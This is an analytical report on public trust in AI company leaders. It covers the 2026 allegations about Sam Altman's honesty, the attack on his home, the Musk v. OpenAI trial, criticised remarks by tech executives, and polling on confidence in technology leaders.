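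The expectation of job losses rose most among adults under 30. Amodei's warning was about this group, who were also the most likely to be looking for entry-level jobs and used chatbots the most. Any of these could explain the rise, so the polls cannot show which one did. To find out, researchers have to show a warning to some people and not to others, as they have done in several experiments on automation.

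## Sam Altman's honesty in question, spring 2026

Amodei's critics argued about whether his forecast of job losses was right and why he made it. In the spring of 2026, Altman faced the more personal question of whether people who deal with him can believe what he tells them. Hardly anyone disputed his ability, since he ran a company that investors valued at $852 billion. Within six weeks, a magazine published a long investigation of his honesty, someone attacked his home, and former colleagues testified about him in court.

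### The New Yorker investigation

In early April, *The New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), the article is more than 16,000 words long and focuses on November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within a week. The board had accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz explained that they call the episode "the blip" and see it as a key to understanding his leadership.

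Their main allegation is that Altman misleads the people he works with. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes his talent for reassuring people that he is on their side as one theme of the article. The article also covers how he presented OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders, which the reporters discussed with the legal scholar Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). If the allegation is true, it bears on the warm reception senators gave him in 2023, because they had little evidence besides his word.

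Many of the people who called Altman deceitful did so anonymously, as NonZero Newsletter points out. Employees and business partners have good reasons to hide their names from someone so influential, but readers cannot tell which of them have a grudge or a competing company. Other accusers had already spoken openly. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, claimed on a podcast in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. OpenAI has said it put the fund in his name to get it started quickly and that he had no financial interest in it.

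OpenAI's main defence is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose results the company announced in March 2024. The firm blamed the firing on a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The finding helps Altman, though a chief executive can mislead his board without obliging it to dismiss him. He also gave Farrow and Marantz many interviews, which an executive with something to hide might well have refused.

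### The attacks on his home

At 3:45 in the morning on Friday 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off and hurt nobody. Police then arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. The company said he had threatened to burn down the building. He faces charges including attempted murder and arson, according to The Decoder.

The police did not comment publicly on his motive. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that he had recently written about fears that AI would "lead to human extinction" (cited in Semafor, *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI*, 2026). PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, said that he had no role in the organisation but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though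 PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Fear of extinction is therefore the most likely motive, but it remained unproven. None of these accounts suggests that he had read the *New Yorker* article or cared whether Altman had misled his board.

Early on Sunday, police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, after a shooting near Altman's home. Some commentators counted the shooting as a second attack on him, but Fortune (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether it was targeted, and OpenAI called it unrelated.

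Violence by one person, or even three, does not show what the public thinks. Some of the people most worried about AI condemned the attacks. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He called the attacks "horrifying" and did not think it fair to blame people who work on AI safety. But he accepted that some listeners could take arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and he wanted a continuing effort to prevent that (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

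### Altman's blog post

On the afternoon after the firebombing, Altman published a blog post. It included a photograph of his husband and their small child, which he hoped would deter the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" because society was going through perhaps its largest change ever. He still thought technological progress could make the future "unbelievably good", and he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Wong, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*).

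Altman also answered some of the criticism of his character. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as saying he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". He apologised to people he had hurt and called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation".

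In his post, Altman called himself "conflict-averse" but did not admit to lying. The term is a kinder explanation of behaviour that others might call dishonest. A manager who hates arguments might let two colleagues each believe they will get the same promotion. When they find out, both will call him a liar, though he may sincerely feel he was only trying to avoid a fight. If something like this happened at OpenAI, the post and the accusations could describe the same conduct. Outsiders who have to rely on Altman's word are no better off under the kinder explanation.

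The most disputed passage was about the press. Altman wrote that there had been "an incendiary article about me a few days ago". He said someone had warned him that the article, coming at a time of great anxiety about AI, made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed the warning aside, but was now awake at night "thinking that I have underestimated the power of words and narratives". He did not name *The New Yorker* or say outright that the article had led to the attack, but many readers would conclude that it had.

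An editor at Transformer, a newsletter about AI, objected that Altman had implied that critical journalism was responsible for the attack. The objection was sound. The article examined Altman's honesty, while the suspect had apparently written about human extinction. If reporters had to drop any story that might anger a violent stranger, they could hardly investigate powerful people. But Altman wrote the post within a day of someone trying to set his house on fire, and he soon replied to the editor on X that he regretted using certain words.

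Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that the executives themselves had taught the public to fear AI. Altman had warned of extinction in 2015 and signed the 2023 statement about it. In a 2025 podcast, he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. The columnist did not suggest that Altman deserved to be attacked. To be consistent, anyone who refuses to blame *The New Yorker* for the firebomb should not blame Altman's old warnings either.

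The columnist's other objection is that Altman's words do not match his company's conduct. Altman wrote that the democratic process should remain "more powerful than companies". Yet OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI developers. It had also recently backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm, as long as it had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. Companies are entitled to lobby, and a firm can support democratic oversight while opposing a particular bill. But someone who knew only Altman's blog post would not have guessed OpenAI's position on either bill.

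### What witnesses said in court

In late April a federal trial began in Oakland, California, over a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024. Musk co-founded OpenAI and was the main funder of the original non-profit. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a money-making business without his knowledge, and he wanted the court to remove Altman. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor of his own company, xAI.

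The trial repeated some of the accusations of dishonesty under oath and with names attached. The Associated Press reporters Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, describe the testimony:

- Toner said the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" that related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. No single incident had led to the decision.
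- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.
- Altman rejected these descriptions. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told Musk's lawyer.

Sutskever has since founded a rival AI company, so he might now gain from damage to Altman. But he wrote the memo before founding it, when he could have lost a great deal in a crisis at OpenAI. He also signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Almost the entire staff signed the letter, and people have often cited it as proof that employees trusted Altman, but Sutskever's explanation shows that at least one person signed for another reason.

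Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a more specific accusation. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had approved skipping a safety review for one of its models. *Musk v altman proved that ai is led by the wrong people* (2026), The Verge Today's repost of an article from the technology site The Verge, is the source for this account. The journalist Keach Hagey had described what appears to be the same incident in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025. Murati also runs a competing company now, and she was recalling a private conversation, but her accusation matters most to the public because outsiders cannot check whether a safety review took place.

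The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that five witnesses described Altman as dishonest, and that he admitted under cross-examination to having "told the occasional lie". Ortutay and O'Brien's long account of his testimony does not mention that admission. Most people could truthfully say the same, so the admission would prove little without details of what the lies were about.

The trial also examined Musk's conduct. Altman testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and that Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Sutskever, who was no longer an ally of Altman's, said Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt "aggressive". Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the trial was "not looking good for any of them".

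### A verdict about dates

In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that if they could not trust Altman, the defendants could not win. The jurors never had to decide whether they trusted him, because on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine found that Musk had sued too late (WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The time limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS.

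The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form and did not reach Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). The verdict therefore neither cleared Altman of dishonesty nor confirmed it. Axios judged that he emerged in a stronger position because he could have lost his job if Musk had won, but that describes his standing at OpenAI more than his reputation. Even a ruling on the substance would mainly have settled whether OpenAI's leaders broke their obligations to a charity, not whether Altman had misled his colleagues about other things.

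### What the polls can show

Several pollsters asked about Altman before or after April 2026. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published two of the earlier polls. Public Policy Polling surveyed 541 registered voters for the first, *National Survey Results* (2025), and Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 for the second, *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Verasight's survey took place less than two weeks after the firebombing and before the trial. The last row gives the figures that YouGov's *Sam Altman* listed in late August, without survey dates.

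| Pollster | Date | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) | Neutral (%) | No opinion or don't know him (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Policy Polling | June 2025 | 14 | 50 | not offered | 36 |
| Morning Consult | December 2025 | 26 | 30 | not offered | 44 |
| Verasight | April 2026 | 18 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| YouGov | shown in August 2026 | 16 | 26 | 15 | 43 |

None of these polls allows a comparison of opinion before and after the *New Yorker* article. Altman's favourable share was eight points lower in April than in December, while his unfavourable share hardly differed. The drop may reflect differences between the polls rather than damage from the article, because Verasight polled all adults and offered a neutral answer, while Morning Consult polled only registered voters and offered no neutral answer.

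The two polls from 2025 show how much results can depend on the pollster. Altman's unfavourable share was 20 points lower in December than in June, and Zuckerberg's was 25 points lower, falling from 74 to 49 percent. Both men are unlikely to have become so much less disliked in six months. Public Policy Polling and Morning Consult probably reached different kinds of voters, and an eight-point gap between two other pollsters could easily have the same cause.

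YouGov's quarterly tracker is the best candidate for a comparison over time because it repeats the same question. In mid-May, YouGov reported that 46 percent of Americans had heard of Altman and 11 percent liked him. By late August, the figures were 57 and 16 percent. Among people who had heard of him, about 24 percent liked him in the May figures and 28 percent in the August ones. He therefore seems to have become better known without becoming less liked by those who knew of him. But without survey dates, it is unclear whether the May figures predate the article, and they omit the share who disliked him.

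Even ideal polls taken before and after the accusations could not isolate their effect. Some people may have felt sympathy for Altman after his home was firebombed, and others may have been reacting to OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department or to his remarks on parenting. Many had probably not followed the story, since nearly a third of adults still did not know who he was. In Oakland, fewer potential jurors knew of Altman than of Musk, even if they knew ChatGPT. TechSpot reported in August that 31 percent of young adults trusted Altman, but there is no earlier result from the same survey, so we cannot tell whether trust in him had fallen.

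## Why executives are called out of touch

An executive can tell the truth and still strike people as out of touch. In 2025 and 2026, critics made that complaint about Altman, about the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and about Marissa Mayer, who once ran Yahoo and now runs an AI start-up called Dazzle. The phrase can mean three different things:

- Executives live differently. They have money and security that most people lack, so they seldom face the problems they talk about.
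- They believe different things, either about AI or about politics in general.
- They misjudge how they sound, so a remark they consider friendly or inspiring annoys the people who hear it.

None of these claims implies the others. A billionaire may share most voters' opinions, and someone on an ordinary salary may give a terrible speech. Each claim needs different evidence: incomes and habits for the first, surveys that ask executives and the public the same questions for the second, and audience reactions for the third.

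### What Altman, Mayer and Schmidt said

On 8 December 2025, Jimmy Fallon, host of the late-night talk show *The Tonight Show*, asked Altman whether he used ChatGPT in raising his eight-month-old son. Garrity quotes the exchange in *OpenAI CEO Says He "Couldn't Imagine" Raising His Newborn Without ChatGPT*. "I do. I mean, I feel kind of bad about it," Altman said, because he was asking a "genius-level intelligence" why his child laughed when he dropped pizza on the floor. He said he could not imagine "figuring out how to raise a newborn" without the chatbot. Then he added, "Clearly people did it for a long time, no problem," and the audience laughed.

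Altman also told a self-deprecating story. A friend with a baby of the same age had asked whether Altman's six-month-old son was crawling yet. He wasn't, so Altman ran to the bathroom and asked ChatGPT whether he should take the boy to a doctor. The reply was that his son was normal, and that a man surrounded by high achievers should perhaps not project that onto his child.

Garrity, writing for a parenting site, was disgusted. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman talks parenthood on Fallon* reports that a popular Reddit post about the remark was titled "We're cooked as a society". The article quotes the sentence about newborns but leaves out Altman's admission that parents had always managed, though it acknowledges that plenty of new parents search the web for symptoms in the middle of the night. Motherly, another parenting site, liked the story, and its *Sam Altman panicked about a baby milestone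 on live TV* called it "the most relatable new-parent panic spiral". Altman was more serious elsewhere in the interview, where he worried about "the rate of change" and said "you could imagine us getting that wrong" (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried about*).

Altman brought up family life again at the end of July 2026, when he posted "a cool use case" for an OpenAI agent on X. Parents could connect their calendars, describe their children's interests and get a daily podcast for the drive to school, about "one kid's soccer game that afternoon", another's birthday and some news. Several mocking replies received far more likes than the post, according to *Sam Altman says a ‘cool use case’ for ChatGPT is a daily* (Van Leuven, 2026). The post is harder to defend than his television remark to Fallon about a frightened father looking for information, because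 the podcast would fill minutes in which a parent and child could have talked to each other.

The backlash against Mayer began with a *New York Times* article of 25 October 2026 about Dazzle, a personal assistant meant for busy mothers. The article opened with Mayer asking the assistant to help describe her daughter in three bullet points for a birthday presentation at school. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Marissa Mayer’s AI backlash reveals a bigger question*, found that the critics included competitors and the kind of mothers Dazzle was meant to attract.

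Mayer replied that she had been testing the product. Her daughters are identical twins, and she wanted to know whether Dazzle could tell them apart in photographs and answer about the right one. "I wasn't making a conscious decision to outsource," she told Hinchliffe, and she was going to make the slide anyway. She agreed that summing up a child in bullet points "feels laughably limiting" (Constantin (2026), in *Marissa Mayer defends using her Dazzle AI to describe her daughter*). She also said she had wanted to see "what deeper threads it might find", and that the result "blew me away" (Loving (2026), in *Ex-Yahoo CEO Defends Using AI to Describe Her Daughter Amid Backlash*). Her explanation is plausible, because founders do test products on their own families. But few readers of the original anecdote would have known about the twins, and The Week's round-up of the affair, *Marissa Mayer*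 (2026), still had the question "Outsourcing parenting to AI?" in its headline two weeks later.

Schmidt gave the commencement address at the University of Arizona on 15 May 2026, at a ceremony that usually draws more than 30,000 guests. According to PC Gamer's *'I understand that fear'* (2026), many students jeered when he mentioned that *Time* had made "the architects of artificial intelligence" its Person of the Year for 2025. Schmidt told them he could hear them. He listed their fears, including "that the jobs are evaporating", and called them "rational", but added that social media companies' algorithms amplified them because "fear earns clicks". The loudest boos came when he said, "Whatever path you choose, AI will become part of how work is done."

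Schmidt also told the graduates in Arizona that if someone offers them a seat on a rocket ship, they should get on without asking which seat, and that they should "find a way to say yes" (Aftermath's *The Kids Are All Right*). Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, told Harvard business students in 2012 that he had used the rocket ship line to persuade her to join Google. It was good advice for someone with a job offer from a fast-growing company, but most of the Arizona graduates had no such offer, and many were worried about being left behind.

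The booing began before Schmidt reached the lectern, so his remarks about AI cannot explain all of it. Student groups had petitioned for a different speaker before the ceremony, according to The Daily Wildcat, the student newspaper. They cited a former partner's lawsuit accusing Schmidt of sexual assault, which he denies, and his reported contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the extent of which the newspaper called unclear.

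The booing of Eric Schmidt was at least the third such incident in two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026). Students at the University of Central Florida had booed a property executive, Gloria Caulfield, for calling AI the "next industrial revolution". At Middle Tennessee State University, the head of a record label told a booing crowd to "deal with it". Neither of them ran an AI company or was famous enough for most students to hold a grudge against them, so their audiences were apparently rejecting what they said about AI rather than the speakers themselves.

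### Whether they live differently

Technology executives are obviously much richer than most people. When Anthropic published its plans to sell shares in October 2026, they showed that each of its seven founders held more than 200 million shares, enough to make all of them billionaires, according to Hinchliffe. Executives' daily habits are less obviously strange. Zuckerberg's long essay of August 2026 describes an assistant that watches him sleep, train and bake with his eight-year-old daughter (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*). Hardly anyone lives like that yet, but using a chatbot for help with a baby is normal. A Lurie Children's Hospital survey published in May 2026 found that 81 percent of parents had used AI for parenting tasks, according to Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026).

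That figure counts a father who once asked for lunch-box ideas the same as a mother who consults ChatGPT every evening. It also doesn't show which tasks parents would refuse to hand over. Nathalie Mansueti Stratton, who co-founded a company that sells a $600 digital family calendar, told Hinchliffe that her customers want AI to "handle logistics" and nothing else. She has a product to sell, and people who spend $600 on a calendar are not typical parents. Still, her distinction fits the reactions fairly well. Parenting writers were divided over Altman's crawling question, which was a request for information. Critics were much harsher about the podcast and the bullet points, which involved knowing and talking to one's own child.

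Executives may also misjudge how common AI is in other people's work. Only 9 percent of American workers earning under $30,000 use it, compared with 34 percent of those earning $100,000 or more, according to *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Stewart and Tanner, 2026). The gap partly reflects differences between jobs, since a cleaner has fewer uses for a chatbot than a lawyer does. But an executive whose friends and employees all earn more than $100,000 will find a much higher share of AI users among them than in a random sample of workers.

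The most important difference between executives and their listeners is what each stands to lose. Schmidt was 71 and very rich when he told the graduates to say yes. If AI removed the entry-level jobs they were hoping for, his own life would hardly change. That gives listeners a reason to discount his advice, but it doesn't make the advice wrong. A young person who refuses to use AI may well have a harder time finding work.

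### Whether they believe different things

Researchers have studied the politics of technology founders more than their views on AI. In February 2017, the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 founders and executives for their paper *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They drew their sample from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, as one of the three researchers explains in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* on Crooked Timber.

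On trade, taxation and social issues, the founders were more liberal than nearly everyone except the most committed progressives, but on regulation they were more conservative than most Republicans, according to an interview with Broockman and Malhotra published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. They were not simply libertarians, since a typical founder would let the government tax the rich to help the poor, but would not let it tell companies how to run their businesses.

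This combination resembles what several AI executives later wrote. Altman proposed taxing companies and sharing out the proceeds, and Amodei has called for a tax on AI companies' sales. Someone who holds such views may sincerely think he is on the public's side, and so be puzzled by a voter who would rather have a say in whether the technology arrives at all than receive a monthly cheque. The survey is a limited guide to 2026 because it took place before Musk and Andreessen backed Trump in 2024, and most respondents ran companies far smaller than Meta or OpenAI. Broockman also cautioned that the study compared founders with other wealthy people, and that "more work remains to be done" on the elites of other industries (PsyPost's *Tech entrepreneurs don’t fit the profile of libertarians or other traditional political* (2018)).

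Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, started from *Forbes* magazine's list of the 100 richest people in technology and analysed what those people wrote on Twitter and on their charities' websites. They used software to count words without regard to order, a "bag-of-words" method, and to score how positive the language was. The technology elite expressed a more meritocratic view than ordinary American Twitter users, putting more weight on talent and effort as the reasons people succeed. They also often promised to make the world a better place, but so did other extremely rich people.

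A belief in merit could explain some of the remarks that offend people. A founder who thinks he succeeded through cleverness and hard work may tell a bookkeeper who has lost her job to learn something new, and mean it as encouragement. But tweets are weak evidence of what rich people believe, because they write them for an audience, sometimes with help from staff. The researchers could also use the accounts of only 30 of the 100, and those who tweet may be unusually fond of talking about success.

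The best comparisons of beliefs about AI itself are between the public and AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew report, compares answers to the same questions from 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work for AI conferences.

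| Opinion (McClain and colleagues) | AI experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 |

The experts were also less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years (39 percent compared with 64 percent).

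*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, covered 71 short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". A group of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rated a random 15 scenarios on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and how good or bad overall. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky, more beneficial and better overall than the public did. Both groups gave similar ratings to AI that makes medical diagnoses and to criminals' use of AI, but they disagreed about AI that decides court cases or makes political decisions.

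Each scenario received about 235 ratings from the public (1,110 × 15 ÷ 71) but only about 25 from experts, so the results for single scenarios are rough. The overall pattern is more reliable because it draws on all the ratings. The researchers also estimated how much risk and benefit each contributed to a person's overall verdict, and found that experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. An expert and a nurse may therefore agree that an AI system would save many patients and occasionally harm one, yet disagree about whether to approve of it. Explaining the facts better would not settle such a disagreement, because both sides already accept the same facts.

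AI experts are not chief executives, who may be more or less hopeful about AI than the experts are. Executives own shares in the technology, which ought to make them more hopeful than professors, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, a danger that few people name as their main worry. Nobody seems to have put Pew's questions to a sample of chief executives. On regulation, experts may be a misleading substitute for executives. Similar shares of experts and the public wanted more control and regulation of AI, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Pew report, while the founders in the 2017 survey were hostile to regulation in general.

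### An industry talking to itself

In the summer of 2026, *Wall Street Journal* columnist Tim Higgins published an account of how the industry lost sight of the public, which is summarised in *AI: The Tech ‘Go-Direct’ Ethos Meets Grassroots AI Revolt* (Parekh, 2026). Higgins thinks that even if OpenAI and Anthropic go public successfully, they will be "birthed as the bad guys". He traces the problem to executives "going direct", and in particular to Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, although some companies had started earlier. Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber and now has an AI start-up, told him the purchase was "the beginning of us being able to speak our minds".

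On this account, the trouble was that executives on friendly podcasts were speaking mostly to venture capitalists, investors and officials in Washington. Those listeners rewarded bold forecasts with money, job applications and praise, so the executives made more of them. Almost none of the listeners feared losing their livelihoods to the product. The industry has since bought some of its own media. In April 2026, OpenAI acquired TBPN, a technology talk show popular with founders, for a reported price in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

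Parekh, who has followed the industry since the 1980s, adds a cause that Higgins does not mention. Zuckerberg and the founders of Google and Palantir hold shares with extra votes, so other shareholders cannot remove them, and he thinks this weakens their incentive to listen to anyone. Microsoft and Nvidia give every share one vote. The trust scores from the Generation Lab survey of young adults can be used as a rough test of his theory. Nadella of Microsoft came first and the two Palantir leaders came last, which fits the theory, but Huang of Nvidia scored no better than Zuckerberg. There are too few companies, and too many other differences between them, for the scores to show whether Parekh is right.

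*WIRED* magazine also accused chief executives of treating the backlash as something they can talk their way out of, and Wilkins (2026) enthusiastically agrees in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*. Wilkins's main example is the 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg called it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". Wilkins argues that people object to what the companies do, such as building data centres near their homes, and that more optimism will not help.

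These accounts are plausible, but they rest on anecdotes and interviews with people in and around the industry. The three incidents only partly fit them. Altman was speaking to a television audience, Mayer to a national newspaper and Schmidt to a stadium, so all three had left the friendly channels. Perhaps years of easy interviews had left them unprepared for strangers. But anything an executive says to millions of people will annoy some of them, and reporters don't cover remarks that nobody minded. Schmidt also knew what his audience feared, since he listed those fears himself. He wrongly thought that naming them and blaming them partly on social media would calm people down.

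A direct test would ask executives to guess the results of opinion polls and compare their guesses with the real figures. Broockman and Christopher Skovron did this with American state politicians, who overestimated how conservative their voters were. If Altman or Zuckerberg guessed that 40 percent of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI, he would be out of touch. A correct guess of 11 percent would mean that he understood the public well enough but disagreed with it.

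### Bad explanations or bad policy

Several people in the industry think it has explained AI badly. Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit and now invests in start-ups, told CNBC in September 2026 that the industry had done a "pretty tone deaf job" of it. He wanted "fewer tweets and more, like, thoughtful conversation", and thought that talk of Terminators distracted people from more ordinary risks (Constantin (2026), in *More banal than people think*). According to Parekh, Altman conceded on a podcast that the field had not explained AI's benefits well. Industry figures disagree about what went wrong. Ohanian and Zuckerberg complain of too much doom, while Amodei, who has issued many of the warnings himself, denies that better marketing is the answer.

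Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, thinks Americans dislike AI because so few companies use it to make products for ordinary people. By his count, 159 of 175 start-ups (91 percent) backed by Y Combinator, an investor in new companies, sell to businesses (Constantin (2026), in *The consumer AI gap*). But a shortage of consumer products can hardly explain the attitudes of young people, most of whom already use ChatGPT.

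Stewart and Tanner argue that executives have misdiagnosed the problem. They observe that technology leaders moved in 2026 from forecasting mass layoffs to saying that AI helps workers, but doubt that this will restore trust. They think young people have concrete grievances about jobs, learning, relationships and the environment, as well as an older distrust of technology companies. They want binding protections for workers, creators and the environment. (Microsoft donates to Brookings, which states that donors do not influence its findings.) Others agree. The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who thinks many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of "the history of technology over the last 20 years". In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman names four causes: fear, hostility to data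 centres, the power of technology billionaires, and "enshittification", the way online services get worse once their users are hooked.

If poor explanation were the main problem, people who know more about AI should dislike it less, but the evidence is mixed. Stewart and Tanner cite a September 2025 Pew survey in which adults under 30 were the most likely to have heard a lot about AI (62 percent) and also the most pessimistic. Among them, 61 percent expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 58 percent expected it to harm people's ability to form meaningful relationships. In research reviewed by Brauner and colleagues, one team found that people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier, while another found that people with more technical skill trusted AI systems more. Hearing a lot about AI also doesn't mean hearing it explained well. Young people may have heard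 mostly warnings, some of them from Amodei.

A better test would give some people a clear and honest explanation, give others nothing, and compare the groups again some months later, while the companies' conduct stayed the same. A lasting improvement in the first group would support Ohanian's view. The industry's change of tone in 2026 can't serve as this test, because Amodei was gloomy again within weeks and people were also reacting to layoffs and data centres at the time.

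In making the case for policy, Stewart and Tanner show that people have real complaints, but they do not show that laws would restore trust. Some of the complaints would be hard to resolve by law. No labour or environmental rule will change the mind of a student who finds AI-generated work "fake and deeply uncool". Many Americans also distrust the government that would write the rules. To show that laws restore trust, researchers would need to measure trust before and after a binding rule took effect, and compare places that adopted it with places that did not. Stewart and Tanner cite no such comparison. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large new data centres that could have allowed one, but the governor vetoed it.

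The evidence so far suggests that complaints about substance explain more of the hostility than poor communication does. Students booed a property executive and a record-label boss who had no part in the industry's essays and podcasts, and young people use the products heavily but have not grown fond of them. But substance and communication are hard to separate, because people who can't see inside a company judge its intentions partly by how its leaders talk. A graduate who hears "find a way to say yes" learns that the speaker isn't giving her the option of saying no. More tactful wording could have hidden that from her, but it wouldn't have given her the option. Executives have also begun to make promises that cost money, such as paying for the electricity their data centres use. Stewart and Tanner regard these promises as voluntary gestures, since a company can drop them when they become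 expensive.

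## What polls of 2025 and 2026 show about trust in AI companies and their leaders

In November 2026, one in three Americans were confident that the leaders of technology companies would act in the public's best interests. Confidence in the companies was also low, and concern about AI had been high since 2023. The national averages don't show that young adults grew much warier in 2025 and 2026 while people in their fifties and early sixties grew less so. The share of people with a positive view of AI ranges from 9 to 46 percent across polls, depending on the question.

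### Confidence in technology leaders

Pew surveyed 3,525 adults from 16 to 23 November 2026, randomly assigning each a questionnaire that asked about either technology company leaders or business leaders. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports the headline result that 33 percent had confidence in technology company leaders. The other figures come from *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), an article on a local news site in New York State.

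| Group | At least a fair amount of confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| The military | 75 |
| Police officers | 71 |
| Religious leaders | 56 |
| Journalists | 52 |
| Business leaders | 38 |
| Technology company leaders | 33 |
| Elected officials | 32 |

Ludwig writes that confidence was lower in technology leaders than in the other groups, but the news article puts confidence in elected officials one point lower. The margin of error for technology leaders is 2.6 points, so they are effectively tied for last place with the elected officials who might regulate AI.

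Technology leaders did five points worse than business leaders in general. Different people rated the two groups, so if both halves of the sample had the same margin of error, the margin for the gap is √(2.6² + 2.6²), or 3.7 points, which is smaller than the gap itself. Most of the low confidence in technology leaders therefore applies to business leaders in general, and a small part is specific to technology.

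Most of the doubt was moderate. In the poll, 4 percent had a great deal of confidence in technology leaders, 29 percent had a fair amount, 45 percent had little and 22 percent had none. Someone with "little" confidence might still believe an executive on a subject where he has nothing to gain. Technology leaders also ranked low in 2019, when Pew Research Center's *Why Americans Don’t Fully Trust Many Who Hold Positions of Power* placed them near the bottom, alongside members of Congress.

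YouGov's question of 13 November 2026 covered only the leaders of major AI companies, while Pew's group also includes the heads of companies that people associate with phones or shopping. The answers may also differ because a respondent could reasonably think an executive keeps his word to customers and still doubt that he puts the public first.

Pew's results deserve more weight than most because of how it finds its respondents. According to *Methodology* (Park, 2026), Pew mails letters, with a payment enclosed, to a random sample of addresses and invites the adult with the next birthday in each household to join a panel that is surveyed regularly. In October 2026, 88 percent of the members Pew contacted took part. But the response rate was 3 percent when counting everyone who ignored the first letter or later dropped out. Pew can adjust its results for age or education more easily than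 for distrust. If distrustful people are less likely to join a panel, even the low levels of trust Pew reports could be slightly too high.

### Ratings of individual leaders

In early 2025, 54 percent of Americans viewed Musk unfavourably, and about two-thirds viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably (Sakla, 2025, *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg*). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) gives ratings of four leaders from its poll of 1–5 October 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from that poll's figures.

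| Leader | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) | No opinion (%) | Favourable among people with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
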